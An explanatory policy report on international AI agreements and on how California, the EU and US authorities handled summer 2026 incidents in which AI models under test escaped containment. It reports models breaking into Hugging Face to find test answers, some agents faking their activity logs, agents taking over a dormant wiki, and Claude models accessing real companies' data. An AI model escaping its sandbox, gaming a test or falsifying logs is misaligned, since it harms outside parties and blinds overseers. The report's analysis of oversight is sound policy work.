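At the New Delhi summit, leading frontier developers and Indian companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments, which the Indian government announced, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). One is to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills, and the other is to test models better in different languages and cultural settings. Testing in more languages has some safety value, but the companies promised nothing about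 weapons, hacking or loss of control, which were central to the 2023 and 2024 summits.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join must make sure people can find out about and challenge AI decisions that seriously affect their rights, and have ways to assess and reduce risks to those rights. The treaty has no compute threshold and doesn't require tests for dangerous capabilities.

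The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. China, India and South Korea had not signed. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratification legally binds a signatory once the treaty is in force.

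The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member. If Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Japan all ratified on 10 December 2026, the three-month waiting period would end on 10 March 2027 and the treaty would take effect on 1 April. The United States signed under President Biden and would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify.

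Even then, the treaty might not apply to a frontier developer directly. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each government chooses between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, so a developer that already complies with the act would probably notice little difference.

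The treaty also excludes national defence and, generally, research on systems not yet available for use. A model that a developer uses only for its own experiments could therefore fall outside the treaty, although California's law covers some of the risks from such models.

The treaty is more useful outside frontier safety. Someone wrongly denied benefits by a government algorithm gains more from a right to challenge the decision than from a developer's report on biological weapons. But the treaty does little to control the most capable models, and as of late October it was not in force anywhere.

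### The United Nations panel and dialogue

All 193 members of the United Nations can take part in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025, together with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The panel has no such control, since it summarises evidence and does not prescribe policy.

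The panel's main output is a yearly report. The assembly asked for the first one in time for the dialogue's opening meeting, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, and a second meeting is due in New York in 2027. The dialogue's output is a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Neither body can make a company hand over information, so the panel has to work largely from published research and what developers choose to disclose. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that these sources will leave out some of the best evidence on how fast AI is improving.

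### Do broader agreements require less?

International agreements on AI with more signatories have generally had weaker commitments. The EU's 27 members share a law with fines. The Bletchley Declaration, with 29 signatories, at least named catastrophic harm, and the 28 signatories in Seoul promised to work on risk thresholds. The roughly 90 signatories in New Delhi made no concrete commitments, probably because the text had to be acceptable to the United States, China and Russia.

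Size isn't the whole explanation, though. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a separate declaration in Seoul, and it was no more demanding than the ministers' statement, which had more than twice as many signatories. The summits also grew as governments' interest moved from risk towards economic growth, and four summits are too few to separate the two effects.

The Hiroshima framework shows the same trade-off among companies. The number of reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in 2026, but the frontier developers' share fell from 12% to about 9%. Support among governments is broader still, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* counted 66 countries and regions in the group backing the process in March 2026. The center welcomed the company reports but argued that voluntary commitments can't provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and it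 urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

Defenders of broad forums reasonably argue that they produce shared definitions and evidence that lawmakers can use later. The best example is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use close versions of it, so a company can usually expect the same product to count as AI under both.

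Influence also runs the other way. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern requirements that the EU's rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU's rules, or about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58). CeSIA's staff say this is convenient because a company can reuse its EU paperwork for a Hiroshima report. Such a report gives EU regulators little new evidence, but it is more useful to readers in countries without a similar law, who can't see what companies send to the AI Office.

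Frontier developers also lack shared definitions where they need them most, because the EU, California and the American federal government still use different tests for which models they cover. Ministers in Seoul promised to work on common thresholds, but each summit has a new host with its own priorities, and the next two chose other subjects. The OECD has permanent staff who can keep revising a definition or a questionnaire between meetings, which is probably why lawmakers have drawn on its work more often than on the summit declarations.

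## How each system responded to the AI agent breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. Regulators in California, Brussels and Washington therefore had to consider, at almost the same time, what a developer owes the authorities when a model harms an outsider during a test.

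### The breaches and how they came out

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, starting in April |
| Days after OpenAI | Meta | A similar escape from testing |
| 5 September | OpenAI | Agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there |
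| 18 September | Google | A Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a hacking test |

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. METR, which investigated the incident with OpenAI's consent, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some faked parts of their activity logs.

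Anthropic began checking its past tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

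When the three Claude models encountered signs that their targets were real, the oldest continued, the second returned to its earlier conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

OpenAI's wiki incident came out when outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had written them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, and not as a security incident.

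### The reporting rules side by side

| System | Deadline | What a developer must report | Does it cover a model under test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, if it is a frontier model |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours in New York | Close to California's list | As in California |
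| EU | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to property | Disputed |
| South Korea | None for a single incident | Results of the developer's system for handling safety incidents | Probably, since the duties run throughout a model's life |
| China | None specific to an AI agent's attack | Illegal content, under the generative AI rules | Not if the model stays in-house |

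California counts its reporting deadlines from the day the developer discovers the incident. The developer must send the report due within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, and must send any warning of imminent danger to an authority that can respond, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents.

In the EU, the duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague.

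The code of practice is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and let users and other third parties report problems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which addresses one reason companies might hesitate to report.

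The deadlines would have made a practical difference in Anthropic's case. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, told its testing partner and the organisations it could reach on 27 July, and published on 30 July. If each rule had applied from the day of discovery, the reports would have been due on these dates:

- New York: 27 July
- EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach: 29 July
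- California: 8 August

Anthropic's public post would have met California's deadline but missed New York's by three days and the EU's by one. The company may have told officials privately before then.

General cybersecurity rules in China and South Korea set strict reporting deadlines. Most network operators in China must report a sufficiently serious incident within four hours, and online services in South Korea must report an intrusion within 24 hours. But these rules mainly put the duty on the organisation that was attacked, which works poorly when that organisation hasn't noticed the attack. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected Claude's intrusion.

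### Why California's law did not apply

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in force, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, however, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

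The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

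The Hugging Face breach involved a loss of control, but nobody was hurt, so it was not the third kind. The harm was also far below the level of deaths or damage that the act counts as catastrophic.

The fourth kind is the closest fit, because it requires no actual harm. Agents that fake their logs are arguably deceiving their developer. The act exempts tests designed to produce deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. It is harder to say whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could reasonably decide that it didn't, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, or that it did, because hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack on a real company while some of them hid what they were doing.

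Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its investigation. The state may already have known about the faked logs from OpenAI, but if it didn't, it had good reason to reconsider the question.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, even if nobody was injured. These terms would have made a report more likely. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument under SB 1047.

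New York's law probably wouldn't have covered the breach either, even if it had already been in force, because legislators aligned its definitions with California's. Its shorter reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet those definitions.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. The two main changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development so that a model could not get around internal controls (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

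OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, as would at least two of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude obtained credentials or company data. Because the definition covers conduct that could have these effects, it avoids SB 53's main weakness, that officials often have to wait for someone to get hurt.

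The wiki takeover probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything and an abandoned website has little confidential information to lose. But the agents passed messages to one another for two months without their developer stopping them, which is the kind of early warning a safety regulator would want. A better amendment would also cover loss of control that affects any outside system, even if the model takes no confidential data.

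California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request, so lawmakers would probably have to wait until 2027 to take up any amendment.

### State attorneys general and the civil suit

State attorneys general relied on older laws. On 4 August, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes, and told the company to preserve its records of the intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

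The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the hack until it had shown it could run them safely. The letter alone couldn't force OpenAI to stop. Fourteen other states joined Iowa, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, and none of the fifteen has its own frontier AI law in force.

Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law by failing to ensure its products were safe, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities.

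Consumer protection law fits this case poorly. It mostly deals with companies that deceive or mistreat their customers, but here the main victim was another company and the model most involved was never on sale. Alabama's case would be stronger if OpenAI had told customers that it kept its test models securely contained.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Unlike the other states, California can rely on a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta may be able to act even if SB 53 doesn't apply.

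SB 53 could still matter to his investigation if OpenAI broke its own safety framework, which must cover internal use of its models. Politico reported that the breach fell outside both the act's disclosure rules and its enforcement rules. That may be right, but it depends on what OpenAI's framework promised.

The Hugging Face breach has also led to a civil lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions among the incidents and cases it tracks. Victims of such a breach can sue without an AI law. The main US federal hacking statute lets them claim damages, but only for intentional or knowing access, and courts haven't settled whose intent counts when a model picks the target. According to KQED, OpenAI told its models to hack, but not to break into another company.

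A negligence claim would avoid the question of intent. The court would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain models it had deliberately made more willing to hack. But American courts often limit negligence claims when the loss is purely financial.

### The federal response

Members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Congress had not passed it by early December.

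Officials can use a kill switch effectively only if they learn about an incident while it is still happening. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its servers when its staff and OpenAI's made contact. Anthropic found its earliest incident about three months late. A federal reporting duty would have to come first, and no American law now in force would clearly have required a report of these breaches.

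The Trump administration responded mainly through September's voluntary accord, which covers this kind of break-in, and its task force's later instruction to report incidents. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic over what a model might help someone do, but the administration is not known to have used that power after models actually broke into companies.

### The AI Office's inquiries

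The EU was the only jurisdiction where a regulator used a frontier AI law to question the companies. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The paper argues that this breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI did not report that in May its models had left another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

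OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this but wouldn't say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring. It is also unclear which deadline applied, since the episode doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. OpenAI says, with some justification, that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment, though the code it signed does set deadlines for more harmful incidents.

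By October, the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and had sent both companies formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

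On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open that month or delay until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could lead to a fine, but opening one would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

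### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Several lawyers argue that the summer's breaches fall within this exemption because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. On that reading, a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell would not count as a product.

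A practical argument also supports the exemption. Developers have to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, sometimes without the usual safeguards. If each failure in a test could bring a large fine, a cautious company might run fewer tests or avoid looking closely at old ones. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it chose to search for them.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In that case, the Commission would be penalising inadequate precautions, using the breach as evidence.

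The Commission's opponents can reply that a general duty over a model's lifecycle can't override an express exemption. Three other points help the Commission more:

- Some of the models were products. GPT-5.6 Sol became widely available in July, and Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as a research model. The exemption is much weaker for a model already on the EU market when the test took place.
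- The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. The act seems to have planned trials outside a laboratory in mind, however, so an accidental escape fits poorly.
- Internal use doesn't always keep a model out of scope. According to the act's Recital 97, the duties don't apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps to build a company's products, or that gets into other people's data, may not meet those conditions.

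*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house. This will matter more as developers rely on unreleased models for AI research.

The Commission has the better case on models that were already on the market. Its case is weaker on OpenAI's prototype, an internal research model that OpenAI found had played the broadest role in the Hugging Face breach. The act's drafters exempted research mainly to protect work that stays in the laboratory, and this work did not stay there. But a court may hesitate to impose a large fine based on what the drafters probably meant.

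Timing is another difficulty, because the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three incidents, the wiki takeover and the RubyGems incident all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The AI Office had also promised to be lenient with signatories of the code until that date. The companies could argue that a fine would punish them retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued into August, or that a company gave incomplete answers in October.

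The act's strongest remedy, an order to take a model off the market, might not change much even after a clear legal victory, because OpenAI has already deactivated the prototype. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. He suggested checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the code, and possibly restricting models' internet access until the companies had dealt with the safety problems. Such a restriction could have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents if someone had checked that it worked.

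### What developers volunteered and what others had to find

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed breaches publicly, though no AI law clearly required them to. Anthropic is the strongest example of voluntary disclosure, because the organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything and it could have kept quiet with little risk of discovery. It also promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one incident and began arranging an outside review by METR.

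OpenAI's disclosure in July was also detailed, but the company had less choice about making it. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before, and investigators there were already reconstructing what had happened. OpenAI was less open about incidents that nobody else had made public. It confirmed the wiki takeover only after researchers had exposed it, and it didn't report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, although it was required to.

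OpenAI's disclosure seems to have done more to uncover other incidents than any reporting rule. Anthropic said OpenAI's announcement prompted it to start its own review, and it urged other laboratories to conduct their own. Such peer pressure is useful but unreliable, because it works best when a breach is already in the news, and even then Google's disclosure came almost two months after OpenAI's.

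Regulators and prosecutors then had to ask for much of the rest. The AI Office wanted more information on how the companies contain their models, the fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its internal records, and Alabama issued a subpoena. A mandatory report with a standard form would have given officials some of this information within days. The EU has such a form, which covers the sequence of events, the causes and the corrective measures. But it helps only if the company knows that the incident has happened and agrees that it must be reported.

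By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty for any of the breaches. More than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, which isn't long for a complex investigation. California's emergency office had decided that the most prominent case didn't require a report, and the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.
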